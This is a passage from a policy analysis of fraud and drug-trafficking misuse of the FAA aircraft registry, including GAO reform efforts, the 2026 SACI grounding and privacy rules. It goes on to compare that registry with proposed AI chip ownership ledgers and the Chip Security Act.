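Carlos Rocha Villaurrutia, another of Mercer-Erwin's co-defendants, used shell companies as well as trusts. Grassley's report says he created more than twelve companies and registered aircraft with the FAA through them. Eight of those aircraft were later involved in drug incidents. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of Texas lists Ford Electric, Texton and TWA International among the companies in *Eight Individuals Indicted for Transnational Drug Trafficking, Money Laundering, and Financial Crimes*. Spreading the aircraft across so many companies made it less likely that anyone searching by owner would connect them.

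Villaurrutia's uncle, Christian Esquino "Ed" Nuñez, was a Mexican national with US convictions for falsifying aircraft logbooks and distributing cocaine. Nuñez first attracted wide attention in December 2012, when a plane owned by Starwood Management, LLC crashed, killing the singer Jenni Rivera. His ownership ties to Starwood were unclear, but he had signed FAA documents as its manager. The DEA had seized two other Starwood planes that year.

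Homeland Security began investigating Villaurrutia about five years after the crash. Agents linked him to his uncle through WhatsApp messages and bank records, including a $250,000 check from Ford Electric's account. In April 2020 the DEA identified TWA International through suspicious wire transfers and learned that it had supplied aircraft later found with drugs on board. That month, Nuñez told agents by telephone that he had received drug money from the Jalisco cartel for aircraft. He had appeared in roughly 75 DEA investigations since 1984.

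These registrations falsely listed the companies as independent US owners. Investigators got company names from the FAA's records, but they learned who was behind the companies from bank records and messages. Better name matching would help, but only up to a point. Even Grassley's report spells Villaurrutia's surname at least three ways, and a search for one exact spelling would have missed the others.

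### The cost of losing an airplane

A Homeland Security agent testified that traffickers bought worn-out aircraft in the United States for about $350,000 to $900,000 as "one-time-use aircraft". They took the planes to Mexico, where they usually kept them for one to six months, but sometimes for a year or more. Pilots then flew to Venezuela, picked up between 200 kilograms and two tons of cocaine, and flew it to Central America. After unloading, crews often burned or buried the plane, which made its ownership harder to trace.

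Agents put the price of cocaine in Dallas at about $25,000 a kilogram. At that price, even the smallest load would sell for $5 million, and the most expensive of these airplanes, at $900,000, would cost 18 percent of that. The cocaine seized in Belize would have sold for about $58 million, and the same airplane would have cost less than 2 percent of that. These sales figures don't subtract what the traffickers paid for the cocaine and for getting it from Central America to Texas. But they could clearly afford to destroy an airplane after each successful flight.

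Most of the FAA's usual penalties are ineffective against traffickers. Revoking a registration does nothing to an owner whose airplane is already a wreck, and a renewal notice that comes after three years, or seven under the current rule, is much too late. Traffickers used the N-number for a few months, while it made foreign authorities less likely to inspect the airplane or force it down. To stop them, the FAA would have had to check the applicant before the registration took effect, or at least before the aircraft left the country.

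### A stolen identity, 22 forged sales and a nominee

GAO describes an LLC that registered an aircraft after listing two members, "John Doe" and a real man whose identity had been stolen. The FAA accepted both names, and the registration stood for about a year. The DEA and the FAA's own law-enforcement agents discovered the problem while investigating US aircraft flying abroad. When the FAA agents contacted the man, he said he had never owned an aircraft or signed the papers. The FAA revoked the registration in 2017. The record helped the agents prove that the application was false, but the only real person it named was the victim of the identity theft.

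The broker with the forged bills of sale wanted to borrow money. In 2010 and 2011 he registered 22 aircraft and pledged them to a bank as collateral. The bank lent him about $3 million for his failing sales business. It discovered the fraud more than a year after he first gave it the documents. He pleaded guilty in 2013, and the court ordered him to repay about $2.4 million.

The real owners had kept possession of the aircraft throughout. One said he couldn't fly his aircraft for two years because the registration was in the broker's name, and another spent thousands of dollars on lawyers to get his back. The registry made this fraud easier because the bank treated FAA certificates as evidence that the broker owned the aircraft, even though registration doesn't prove title.

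Investigators had more success in the nominee case. Law-enforcement officers learned that a foreign national was buying an aircraft, and that a US corporation was acting for people with ties to the Sinaloa Cartel. The corporation falsely told the FAA that it owned the aircraft, and the FAA registered it in 2014. Officers who knew about the scheme seized the aircraft shortly after the final payment, so the false entry lasted only a short time. Law enforcement had previously investigated the same corporation for false registrations, but the FAA still accepted its new application.

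These officers had already received a tip, so the registry didn't reveal the scheme to them. But the false statement of ownership in the registry gave the government one of its grounds for permanently taking the aircraft in 2016. A chip ledger that required buyers to declare who they were acting for would provide the same sort of evidence, even if officials couldn't check every declaration. It would be less useful against a company like AGC, which openly registered as a trustee.

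### Why nobody knows how common misuse is

In March 2018, FAA lawyer A.L. Haizlip told an industry conference that an internal audit had found illicit use of only a "very, very small percentage" of US-registered aircraft, according to AIN. He said he was giving his personal observations, and AIN's report includes no figure or method. Two years later, FAA officials told GAO that the agency hadn't done a fraud risk assessment of the registry.

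Haizlip was probably right about the percentage. If all 120 aircraft at Romero's peak had been on the US register, they would have made up 0.04 percent of it. But 120 flights with the smallest typical load would carry 24 metric tons of cocaine, so a tiny share of registered aircraft can do great harm. Misuse seems to have been much more common at AGC than on the register as a whole. The ten aircraft that Mercer-Erwin reportedly admitted deregistering were nearly 1 percent of the 1,000 or more that AGC held in trust.

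The published cases don't show how common abuse is across the whole register. GAO chose closed cases partly by reading Justice Department press releases, which mostly announce successes. WFAA looked at Onalaska because a thousand aircraft were registered in a town without an airport. It might not have noticed a trustee with the same clients in a large city. Most of the details about AGC come from prosecutors and their witnesses, although the jury heard the defense before it convicted.

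A complete list of seizures would still miss aircraft that nobody caught or could identify. Bellingcat counted at least 21 aircraft that Venezuelan forces destroyed since 2019, but some were too badly damaged to trace, so the 12 it linked to the US register are a minimum. Bellingcat also relied heavily on statements by Venezuelan officials, which it couldn't always confirm. An N-number on a wreck may be false, as AGC said of the airplane that crashed in Mexico. When an owner cancels a registration after a drug flight, the file may look like one for a legitimate export.

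The best way to estimate the rate of illicit use would be to investigate a random sample of registrations thoroughly, but the sample would have to be very large. If one aircraft in 1,000 were in illicit use, a random sample of 1,000 would contain none about 37 percent of the time. Estimating that rate to within 50 percent of its true value, with 95 percent confidence, would take about 15,000 investigations. Many would require bank records and interviews abroad, and a careful nominee could still go undetected.

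## What happened when the government tried to fix the registry

Even without a reliable estimate of misuse, it was clear that the FAA wasn't checking applicants. In March 2020, GAO made 15 recommendations, most of them about learning who the applicants were and using that information. As of GAO's latest updates, in December 2025, the FAA had completed four of them and part of a fifth.

| What GAO asked the FAA to do | Recommendations | Status in December 2025 |
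|---|---|---|
| Assess fraud risks and plan a response | 3 | All closed |
| Collect identity data on individuals and company owners | 2 | Both open |
| Verify applicants and dealers | 1 | Open |
| Raise fees to cover the cost of checking | 1 | Open |
| Make ownership records searchable and link them | 2 | One closed, one open |
| Screen for sanctions and signs of fraud, and act on the results | 3 | All open |
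| Create ways to suspend or revoke dealers' certificates | 1 | Open |
| Share information with law enforcement | 2 | One open, one partly addressed |

The first three recommendations that the FAA completed were for documents it could write on its own. A single fraud risk assessment satisfied two of them, and a strategy for handling the risks satisfied the third. The FAA had completed no others by April 2024, when GAO warned Congress in *Aircraft Registrations* (2024) that the registry remained vulnerable to fraud.

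The fourth was more practical. The FAA turned the ancillary files into searchable PDFs, so investigators can now search trust agreements and similar papers for a name. But a search won't necessarily show whether the person is a beneficiary or a lawyer, and it can't find names that are missing from the files.

After nearly six years, the FAA had implemented four of the 15 recommendations, or 27 percent. Federal agencies overall had implemented 77 percent of the recommendations that GAO made to them five years earlier, and the Department of Transportation 70 percent, according to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026). The comparison is a little unfair to the registry because several of its open recommendations depend on the same new regulation or the same computer system, so one delay counts several times. The record is still poor, given that the FAA had agreed to make the changes.

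### A rule, an agreement and a daily email

In March 2021, the FAA told GAO that it could collect more personal information from individuals without writing a new regulation. Two years later, the FAA said it expected to start writing one by December 2023. It sent a proposal to its rulemaking office in November 2024, which was still considering it in December 2025.

The proposal is supposed to support three GAO recommendations. GAO wants the FAA to record each individual's date of birth and driver's or pilot's license. For companies that aren't publicly traded, it wants similar details about anyone who owns more than 25 percent of the aircraft, plus taxpayer numbers for any companies among those owners. It also wants the FAA to verify what applicants submit. Congress first asked for license and tax numbers in 1988, and in 2024 it ordered the FAA to carry out GAO's open recommendations.

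The FAA has kept its forms short. In a December 2025 notice, it described registration as gathering "minimal required information". Drone owners list the engine type and number of seats, among other things, on a new affidavit, and owners declaring an international flight give the date and destination on another new form. As the FAA describes them, neither form collects the owner's date of birth or license number.

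Data sharing has also been slow, even for data the FAA already has. The agency expected to sign written agreements with law enforcement by the end of 2023. It then moved the date for its agreement with Homeland Security Investigations to December 2024, and again to early 2025. In December 2025, FAA lawyers were still reviewing the text. Homeland Security had lent the registry a liaison officer for two months in 2023, but a reorganization interrupted the arrangement.

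The FAA began sending Homeland Security investigators its declarations of international operations without a signed agreement, and by June 2025 it was doing so every day. If it had done this in 2019, investigators could have looked into the Gulfstream N311BD before it left for Mexico.

This reform addresses a failure in the case files more directly than any other so far. It required no new information from owners and no new regulation. But investigators still have to decide which declarations deserve attention, and most come from people with nothing to hide. The FAA's examples of users of the form are airlines and small businesses.

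### An identity check that leaves little behind

The FAA opened its electronic filing system, CARES, to aircraft applicants in December 2022. An applicant enters personal details, and CARES sends them to an outside company for verification. The FAA told GAO in March 2023 that the system then permanently keeps only the person's name, physical address and statement of citizenship.

This is an improvement on accepting a signature. The LLC that listed "John Doe" as a member might have failed such a check if it covered members. But a thief with enough of a real person's details might pass, and a nominee would pass easily because their identity is genuine. Some applicants can presumably avoid the check altogether. In January 2026, the FAA still accepted documents with an original signature in blue ink, according to *FAA Orders Surrender of Aircraft Registration Certificates Issued to Southern Aircraft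 Consultancy* (2026), a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

Discarding the details protects owners, because hackers can't steal a date of birth that the FAA doesn't have. The inspector general's 2013 findings about the registry's servers give owners good reason to worry about theft. But discarding the details also limits later checks. If the Treasury sanctions a man with a common name two years after he registers an airplane, the FAA can't use his date of birth to tell him apart from other owners with that name.

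A chip ledger could instead record only which company ran the check, when, and under what reference number. Investigators with a court order could then ask that company for the details. This would work only if the company were required to keep the details, which would move the security problem to the company without removing it.

CARES can also use a common identifier to link people to the corporations and LLCs they are involved with. The FAA said in 2024 that this covered 88 percent of applicants, including individuals. Such a link could have connected some of the dozen companies that Carlos Rocha Villaurrutia created, if he appeared in their papers under his own name.

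Another safeguard blocks people using an internet address in a sanctioned country from opening an account. It probably stops very few people, because anyone with a US intermediary can have the intermediary file for them.

Several of the remaining recommendations depend on CARES becoming the official "system of record". The FAA first told GAO this would happen in late 2025, then in early 2026, and the Department of Transportation now plans full operation for fall 2026. The 2024 law set a deadline for four recommendations, including sanctions checks and analysis of suspicious patterns. The deadline was January 1, 2026, or 90 days after the FAA implements CARES. All four were still open in December 2025.

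### The $5 fee

When GAO reported in 2020, the registration fee had been $5 since 1964, and it was still $5 in January 2026 (FAA 2026). Consumer prices have risen roughly tenfold since 1964.

At that price, applications from fiscal year 2024 would have brought in about $372,000. That might pay for three or four examiners, but not for interviews, foreign company searches or much else that could expose a nominee.

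GAO asked the FAA to set a fee that covers the cost of collecting and verifying information and keeps pace with inflation. The FAA first said it needed six months of data from CARES. It has since built a cost model for recovering the registry's full costs, and it planned to issue an advance notice before making a formal proposal. The notice would also cover fees for pilots' certificates and medical certificates. Combining the fees may save the agency work, but it gives every pilot a reason to object to a change that could have been limited to aircraft owners. In December 2025, the fee proposal was with the rulemaking office too.

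A higher fee needn't be the same for everyone, because a trust for a foreign company takes much more work to check than a two-seater registered in its owner's name. Foreign owners already pay far more than the FAA's $5 fee to get an N-number. Southern Aircraft Consultancy, a British trustee, advertised a priority trust agreement for £390 plus tax, about $525.

### Hundreds of aircraft grounded in a day

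Southern Aircraft Consultancy Inc. (SACI), which operated from Norfolk, England, had held title to aircraft for foreign owners for more than 20 years. On January 13, 2026, the FAA told the company that all its registration certificates were invalid because it had not met the US citizenship requirements when it applied for them. The aircraft had to stop flying immediately, and SACI had 21 days to return the certificates.

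Reports differ on how many aircraft this affected. Corporate Jet Investor's *FAA grounds 700-plus aircraft ruling registrations invalid* gives 803 invalid registrations and more than 700 grounded aircraft. AIN's *FAA Grounds 800 Aircraft Due to Invalid Registrations* (2026) gives about 800, of which 52 were turboprops, business jets or turbine helicopters. A month later, AIN's *FAA Aircraft Grounding Places Spotlight on Trust Selection* (2026) put the total at nearly 650, and ch-aviation says more than 600. Some of the registered aircraft may no longer have been fit to fly, which could explain part of the difference.

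The FAA didn't say publicly which part of the citizenship test SACI had failed. In a letter to clients that appears in FLYER's *Grounded! N-registered aircraft held in trust with Southern Aircraft Consultancy*, the company said the FAA seemed to have based its decision on staff in the UK administering all the trusts. The company called the decision "a complete shock", said previous legal advice had found it compliant, and promised to challenge the FAA.

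Jack Gilchrist, a lawyer who worked on re-registering the aircraft, gave AIN a different explanation. He said SACI had once clearly met the requirements, but its ownership had passed down within a family "through death and so on". Both could be right, because the citizenship test covers both votes and actual control. If Gilchrist is right, SACI's statements about its citizenship were true at first and later became false without anyone at the FAA noticing.

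David Hernandez, the aviation lawyer who commented on the Mercer-Erwin verdict, told Corporate Jet Investor that a trustee needs only an affidavit to establish its citizenship with the FAA. SACI was the registered owner of the airplane that crashed in January 2019, killing the soccer player Emiliano Sala and the pilot, David Ibbotson. Hernandez said the crash had obliged the FAA to investigate, and asked why it then took almost seven years to act.

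### What the grounding cost, and whom

SACI's clients were the first to suffer from the penalty, though the FAA didn't accuse them of anything in its notice. Owners in the United States could reapply and fly on temporary authority, but owners in Europe had to wait for a new certificate. CAA's *Grounding of United States of America (N) Registered Aircraft held in trust* (2026), an alert from the British aviation regulator, told owners not to fly and warned that their compulsory insurance might be affected. The Irish regulator's notice, IAA's *Grounding of N-Reg aircraft held in trust with SACI flying in Ireland* (2026), gave similar advice and a contact address for anyone who wanted to move to the Irish register.

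A volunteer search-and-rescue service in the Channel Islands lost the use of its aircraft, according to AVweb's *FAA Action Grounds Hundreds of N-Registered Aircraft*. The head of the British pilots' association, AOPA UK, said the FAA's decision had nothing to do with maintenance or flight safety.

Losing a registration was also a problem for lenders. Hernandez said it probably puts the borrower in default on a loan secured by the aircraft. Greenberg Traurig advised lenders to work with borrowers to re-register the aircraft and to make sure their own claims kept priority over those of other creditors.

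SACI found a buyer within a day. Valiair, a trust company in Wyoming, agreed to buy all of SACI's stock, replace its officers and move its operations to the United States, according to Corporate Jet Investor's *Valiair to acquire Southern Aircraft Consultancy following FAA action*. Because SACI would still hold title, the owners could avoid transferring their aircraft to a new trustee, but each aircraft needed a new application.

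The FAA began issuing temporary certificates on January 23, ten days after the grounding, to owners who had returned their old ones and filed new papers (Lynch (2026), in *FAA Issuing New Registrations for Grounded SACI Aircraft*). Gilchrist's firm praised the agency's speed and expected to finish within several weeks. The firm worked for SACI and Valiair and needed the FAA's cooperation, so its praise is not fully independent evidence, but the dates support it. It is unclear whether every aircraft returned to the register, or whether SACI pursued its challenge after the sale.

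Lawyers who work with trusts say the case was a one-off. Scott McCreary told AIN that he knew of no general increase in scrutiny of the 10,000 or more aircraft in trusts. NBAA (2026) advised owners to investigate a trustee before hiring it and to keep monitoring it afterwards. That is sensible advice for owners, but the FAA had been receiving SACI's applications for two decades and was much better placed to check them than a private pilot in Guernsey.

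The episode shows that the FAA can enforce its eligibility rules firmly when it decides to, but also why it might hesitate, since a late discovery about one trustee disrupted hundreds of owners. There are far fewer trustees than aircraft, so checking each trustee's citizenship every year would take comparatively little work. If a chip ledger let custodians register chips for clients, its operator would have the same reason to check the custodians often, because a mistake about one could make thousands of entries unreliable.

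None of this revealed the beneficial owners. The FAA had objected to the trustee's citizenship, and an aircraft that returned to the public registry with Valiair as SACI's owner is still listed there under a trustee's name.

### Hiding names from the public

While GAO was asking the FAA to collect more information about aircraft owners, Congress was moving to reduce how much the agency makes public. Section 803 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 lets private owners ask the FAA to withhold their names, addresses, telephone numbers and email addresses from the public. The section overrides the Freedom of Information Act, so reporters can't obtain the withheld details through a records request, but AAAE notes that the FAA may still share them with other parts of government.

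A few days after opening the request system in March 2025, the FAA asked for comments. According to Cozen O'Connor's *FAA Proposes to Increase Privacy for Private Aircraft Owners and Operators* (2025), one question was what would happen if the agency removed all private owners' details automatically instead of waiting for owners to opt out.

The FAA received more than 300 comments. AIN's *FAA Privacy NPRM Sparks Complex Legal, Financial, and Airport Concerns* describes many of them. Its title is misleading because an NPRM is a notice of proposed rulemaking, and the FAA had asked for comments without yet proposing a rule. Owners' groups supported more privacy. NBAA said that public data had helped people engage in "flight-stalking", and AOPA complained that people were using tracking and registry data for lawsuits and landing fees. AOPA said pilots had spent more than $600 million on equipment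 that broadcasts an aircraft's position, on the understanding that it was for air traffic safety.

Title companies were alarmed. Clay Healey of AIC Title Service compared buying an aircraft without ownership data to buying a house without checking the title. His colleague Bruce Marshall agreed that stopping people from tracking flights was a reasonable aim, but said the FAA was confusing flight data with ownership data.

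Marshall's distinction is a good one. Owners who fear being followed could get much of the protection they need if the public couldn't link an aircraft's movements to its owner. Buyers don't need an airplane's flight history, but they do need to know who can sell it. The logic of *Philko* also supports the title companies, since the law can hardly hold buyers to records they aren't allowed to read.

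Other objections came from people who use the registry for purposes unrelated to title. The airport in Bozeman, Montana, said it needed owners' details to collect landing fees, and Missouri's revenue department said it needed them to collect taxes. The pilot groups want to stop both uses.

By March 2026, the owners' side was unhappy too. NBAA's *Ensuring Effective FAA Data Protections* (2026) says that the first privacy measures had "unintended consequences" and that progress was slow. Ryan's *Pilot Groups Press FAA On Aircraft Registry Data* (2026) reports that the pilot groups asked for less disclosure in their July letter but accepted that government bodies with a legitimate need should keep their access. AOPA's Jim Coon objected to "unfettered access for almost any purpose", citing the collection of airport fees as an example.

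The groups' best point is that registration is compulsory. Unlike most other hobbies, flying a small airplane requires giving the government a home address, which it then publishes online next to the number painted on the airplane.

Some commenters proposed tiered access, in which title companies, airports and officials could see full records but the general public could not. This seems the best compromise for most users, but it would exclude some people who have found real problems, such as the television reporters who noticed the aircraft in Onalaska. AAAE argues that section 803 protects only individuals, in which case a company such as Aircraft Guaranty would have stayed visible, though a broader rule might hide more. The FAA could reduce the loss of public information by publishing the number of aircraft registered in each town, which would have revealed the unusual number in Onalaska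 without naming anyone.

### Owners whom the government no longer records

Section 803 leaves the owner's details in the FAA's files, but a change at the Treasury Department in August 2026 means the government won't have some details at all.

The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required many companies, including LLCs formed to own airplanes, to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). A final rule that took effect on August 14 permanently exempts US companies, according to *U.S. Aircraft LLCs Get Relief From Federal Reporting Requirements* (Daleo, 2026). FinCEN will also delete the information it already has about US individuals. Foreign companies covered by the law must still report their foreign beneficial owners.

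NBAA, which had raised privacy concerns about the law, said the rule "slightly narrows" the range of companies that must report. That seems to understate the change, since the exemption covers every domestic aircraft LLC and LLCs held nearly a fifth of the register in 2018.

The privacy measures and the Treasury rule can look alike to an owner, but they leave investigators in different positions:

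| Measure | What happens to the owner's details | What investigators can get from that agency |
|---|---|---|
| Section 803 | The FAA keeps them but withholds them from the public | Whatever the owner filed |
| CARES identity check | The FAA sends them for checking and keeps only some | The name, address and citizenship statement |
| Treasury rule of August 2026 | US companies don't report them, and FinCEN deletes those of US individuals | Nothing about the owners of a US company |

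There are reasonable arguments for the exemption. Without it, every honest owner of an aircraft LLC would have had to file a report and keep it up to date. A national list of company owners would also attract hackers. And a trafficker who was willing to lie to the FAA could have lied to FinCEN too.

The last argument is weaker than it seems, because investigators can use a false report as evidence, as they did in the nominee case. An honest report lets them rule out an innocent company without weeks of work. A list of owners would also have helped agents trace ownership through some layers of companies faster, even if the worst offenders had stayed off it.

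The rule also makes GAO's recommendation on company owners more important. If FinCEN had kept collecting owners' names, the FAA might have been able to look up an LLC's owners in FinCEN's list. Now the FAA would have to collect the names itself, under a regulation it hasn't yet proposed. Investigators can still ask a company's bank, but they first have to find out which bank it used.

Withholding names is also much easier to reverse. If Congress decided that section 803 had gone too far, the FAA could put the names back on its website from its own files. If Congress decided that it did want records of company owners, the Treasury would have to ask every company again, including those that had since sold the airplane and closed down.

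## How far an AI chip resembles an aircraft

In 2023, researchers proposed a central record of AI chip owners, and by December 2026 Congress was close to letting the Commerce Department keep a similar one. Whether such a record would have the same problems as the aircraft registry depends partly on how similar chips are to aircraft.

### Two proposals from 2023

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way for governments to check that nobody has trained a large AI model in breach of agreed rules. Chips would log traces of their work, and inspectors would read the logs from a random sample of chips. To draw that sample, the inspectors would need a list of every chip and its owner.

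The list would start at the factory, where an international group of governments would monitor production lines. Companies would account for the silicon as it moved on for cutting and packaging, and the last holder would be responsible for any that went missing. When a finished chip reached its owner, its unique ID would go into a "chip owner directory" under that owner's name. The directory would also record later resales and damage, and the random inspections would show whether it was still accurate.

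*Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), by Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had a narrower aim. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had no reliable way of knowing where exported chips were supposed to be, so Fist and Grunewald wanted it to set up a registry, with owners reporting when they resold, destroyed or lost a chip. Every two weeks BIS would pick chip IDs at random, and the owners would mail those chips to a nearby US government office. Staff would check the ID, look for tampering and return the chip within a day or two.

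The number of inspections follows from a short calculation. If *N* chips out of a stock of *S* have been smuggled, a random pick misses them with probability 1 − *N*/*S*, and *n* picks all miss with probability (1 − *N*/*S*)ⁿ. To be confident to degree *p* of catching at least one:

*n* = ln(1 − *p*) ÷ ln(1 − *N*/*S*)

If 10,000 of 1 million chips have been smuggled, inspecting 229 chips at random gives about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of them. Repeating this every six months takes about 460 inspections a year, or roughly one chip in 2,000.

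For a world stock of 10 million chips, CNAS's plan would require inspecting about 5,000 chips a year and Shavit's about 232,000. Shavit's plan would take some 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. It requires more inspections because it is designed to detect, within 30 days, a training run that about 1,300 fast chips could finish in a month, whereas CNAS's is designed to detect 10,000 missing chips within six months.

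Both plans depend on a fairly accurate list. The CNAS formula gives the number of inspections needed to catch a smuggled chip, but an honest owner with an out-of-date entry would fail an inspection too. GAO found that 9 percent of aircraft registrants' addresses matched no valid postal address. If 9 percent of chip entries were wrong for innocent reasons, 229 inspections would find about 21 of these errors and about two smuggled chips.

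Shavit used nuclear inspection as a model, and CNAS pointed to an existing rule that required exporters of certain high-performance computers to file reports. Applying the aircraft evidence to either plan is an inference.

### What was before Congress in December 2026

The bill closest to these ideas is the *Chip Security Act*, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025. It would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require that every covered chip have a means of verifying its location before export. License holders would have to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to a different user or had been tampered with. Commerce could also verify who owned an exported chip and keep a record of each chip's location and "current end-user".

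A record of end-users would not quite be an ownership record, because an end-user is closer to an aircraft's operator, whom the FAA leaves out of its registry. The end-user's name may be more useful than the owner's for export control, since the worry is about who uses the chips. But the record wouldn't necessarily show who owned the chips and could sell them next.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a looser version in March 2026. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), it allowed a year for the first requirements, and the "security mechanisms" could include on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers. Commerce would choose among them, as Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The record of locations and end-users stayed optional. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, thinks it should be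 compulsory because it would help enforcement now and could help verify a treaty later.

Rehman assumes that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines. Huizenga described the industry's role more favorably, saying in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast HFAC Advances Chip Security Act* that the bill benefited from "industry feedback". A June text filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) still included the one-year deadline.

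The Congressional Budget Office expects the committee's version to need $12 million through 2031 and ten full-time employees to write rules, process licenses, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. CNAS estimated that its registry and inspections would cost about $11 million a year. The bill wouldn't require Commerce to build a full ledger with inspections, and the budget estimate makes sense only if Commerce doesn't build one.

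Companies that make, sell or transfer advanced chips without needing a license would have to give the Commerce Department information on request. The budget office expects them to have that information readily available. There is reason to doubt this, since the five largest aircraft trustees couldn't give auditors the details of most of their foreign owners.

The bill was not yet law on December 5, 2026. In July, Senate leaders prepared to add it to the annual defense bill along with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, two acts that would restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defense bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). On December 3, Senate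 Banking chair Tim Scott signaled support for the chip measures (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Scott's was the last approval the measures needed, and negotiators expected to release the combined text within days, according to Faisal (2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the package has good prospects.

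The Commerce Department controls chips through licenses, and still allows Nvidia's H200 into China case by case. The controls also cover re-export and transfers within a foreign country, so an owner abroad may already need permission to resell. This is stricter in principle than the aircraft rules, under which a seller reports the sale afterwards, but Commerce learns of a chip's resale only if the owner applies for a license.

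The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, that it could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said the company put nothing in writing. Google already uses some of the technology to verify remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its own data centers, according to CNAS (2024), though a company can check its own chips more easily than a government can check everyone's.

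### Two smuggling cases from March 2026

*AI Chip Smuggling*, a paper from the British research institute BISI, describes two prosecutions. In one, US authorities arrested Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, on March 19, 2026. They accused Liaw and two colleagues of diverting servers with Nvidia chips to China through Taiwan and southeast Asia in 2024 and 2025. BISI puts the scheme at $2.5 billion. The defendants allegedly faked documents to hide the diversion and set out dummy equipment to pass audits.

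A few days later, after an FBI investigation, authorities arrested three people over an order for 750 servers worth about $170 million. The false document in that case was a signed certification that the equipment was not going to China.

If these allegations are true, an ownership ledger might not have helped even if it was accurate. Whoever ordered the 750 servers could have registered them truthfully in the buyer's name and then sent them to China. The alleged lie was about the destination and was made through self-certification, the method the FAA relied on. The committee's version of the Chip Security Act would also let Commerce accept legal attestations as a security mechanism.

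Dummy equipment would be much less likely to fool an inspector who read the ID from each chip, as both 2023 proposals require, than one who only counted boxes.

Estimates of how many controlled chips are smuggled into China have risen sharply. In 2023, Fist and Grunewald guessed that the number that year would be in the hundreds, or perhaps the low thousands. For 2024 they estimated between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, according to CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security* (2025). Even 10,000 chips are enough for a large training cluster. The range is wide because smugglers don't report their sales, so the estimate relies on a probabilistic model and open-source evidence.

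### Numbers, prices and lifetimes

AI chips already outnumber aircraft several times over. CNAS estimated the stock of exported controlled chips at about 1 million in 2023, when the market was growing by roughly 30 percent a year. It designed its full inspection program for up to 70 million chips. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for tighter controls, cites an estimate that Chinese buyers wanted 1.8 million chips a year of a single Nvidia model, the H20, which is six times the number of aircraft on the US register.

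| Feature | US civil aircraft | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Number | About 300,000, nearly stable | About 1 million exported controlled chips in 2023, and growing fast |
| Yearly flow | 74,431 registration applications in fiscal 2024 | Chinese demand for one model estimated at 1.8 million |
| Price | $350,000 to $900,000 for the worn-out aircraft that traffickers bought | About $40,000 in CNAS's 2023 costing |
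| Identifier | N-number on the outside, plus the maker's serial number | Serial number, often burned into the chip |
| Useful life | Often decades | Much shorter, because newer chips quickly outperform it |
| Resale | Bills of sale go to the FAA | No central count |
| Lender's claim | On file against the aircraft | In the US, usually on file against the borrower |
| Use from a distance | A crew normally has to be on board | A customer can rent it from another country |

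A single chip costs far less than an airplane, so its owner will tolerate less paperwork. But smugglers and data centers deal in bulk, and 10,000 chips at $40,000 each cost $400 million. The 750 servers in the March case cost about $227,000 each, roughly two-thirds of what traffickers paid for their cheapest aircraft. Registering servers instead of chips would mean fewer entries, but people can take the chips out of them.

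Chipmakers often burn the serial number into the chip, where an inspector can read it electronically and by eye. The number should survive a move to another server, whereas an aircraft's N-number can be painted over. The ID can still be attacked. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's electronic protections, but expects most attacks of this kind to leave damage that an inspector would notice.

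Chips also break often. CNAS estimated that about 5 percent of Nvidia's A100 chips fail each year in heavy use, and a study of one older supercomputer implied 28 percent. Even at 5 percent, 50,000 chips in a stock of 1 million would fail each year. Owners would repair some and return them to service, and the rest would leave the ledger as scrap. An owner who had sold 10,000 chips to a smuggler could report them as dead. Reported failures would then rise by a fifth, which might be mistaken for a year with more breakdowns than usual. An aircraft owner could make the same kind of false report, since the FAA doesn't ask for a scrapyard receipt, but far fewer airplanes wear out each year.

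One advantage of a chip's short useful life is that an old, wrong entry would probably matter less than a new one. According to CNAS, performance per dollar was doubling about every two years, so by the end of a seven-year aircraft certificate new chips would offer about 11 times as much. For the same reason, a renewal every seven years would come too late to protect the chips that matter most.

Remote use is harder to fit into an aircraft-style record. A charter customer has to board the airplane, so there is a crew who saw him and an airport where he landed. Someone renting a chip through a cloud service may never enter the country where it is. Even without smuggling, three parties can be involved: the company that owns the chip, the data center that houses it and the customer who runs programs on it. CNAS would make the owner responsible for getting the chip from whoever has it. This would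 establish who must answer an inspection, but not what the customer was doing. Shavit's logs are meant to show that. An investigator with only an ownership ledger would at most learn which cloud company to ask.

### Running out of sight

An aircraft has to appear in public to be useful. It carries its N-number on the outside and its certificate on board, and it lands at airports where officials can ask about both. Much of the detective work in the trafficking cases started with the number on a wreck or on a jet that foreign police had seized. Strangers can also look up a passing airplane, which annoys the owners' groups. So a wrong entry can come to light even if nobody at the FAA is looking for it.

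Unlike an aircraft, an AI chip sits in a server in a building that few people enter, where no airport inspector will come across it. It also runs equally well whether or not it is registered. People outside the FAA could see aircraft and look up their numbers, yet one in three of the agency's records was questionable by 2010. A chip ledger that relied only on owners' reports would have less outside help in finding errors and could easily be less accurate.

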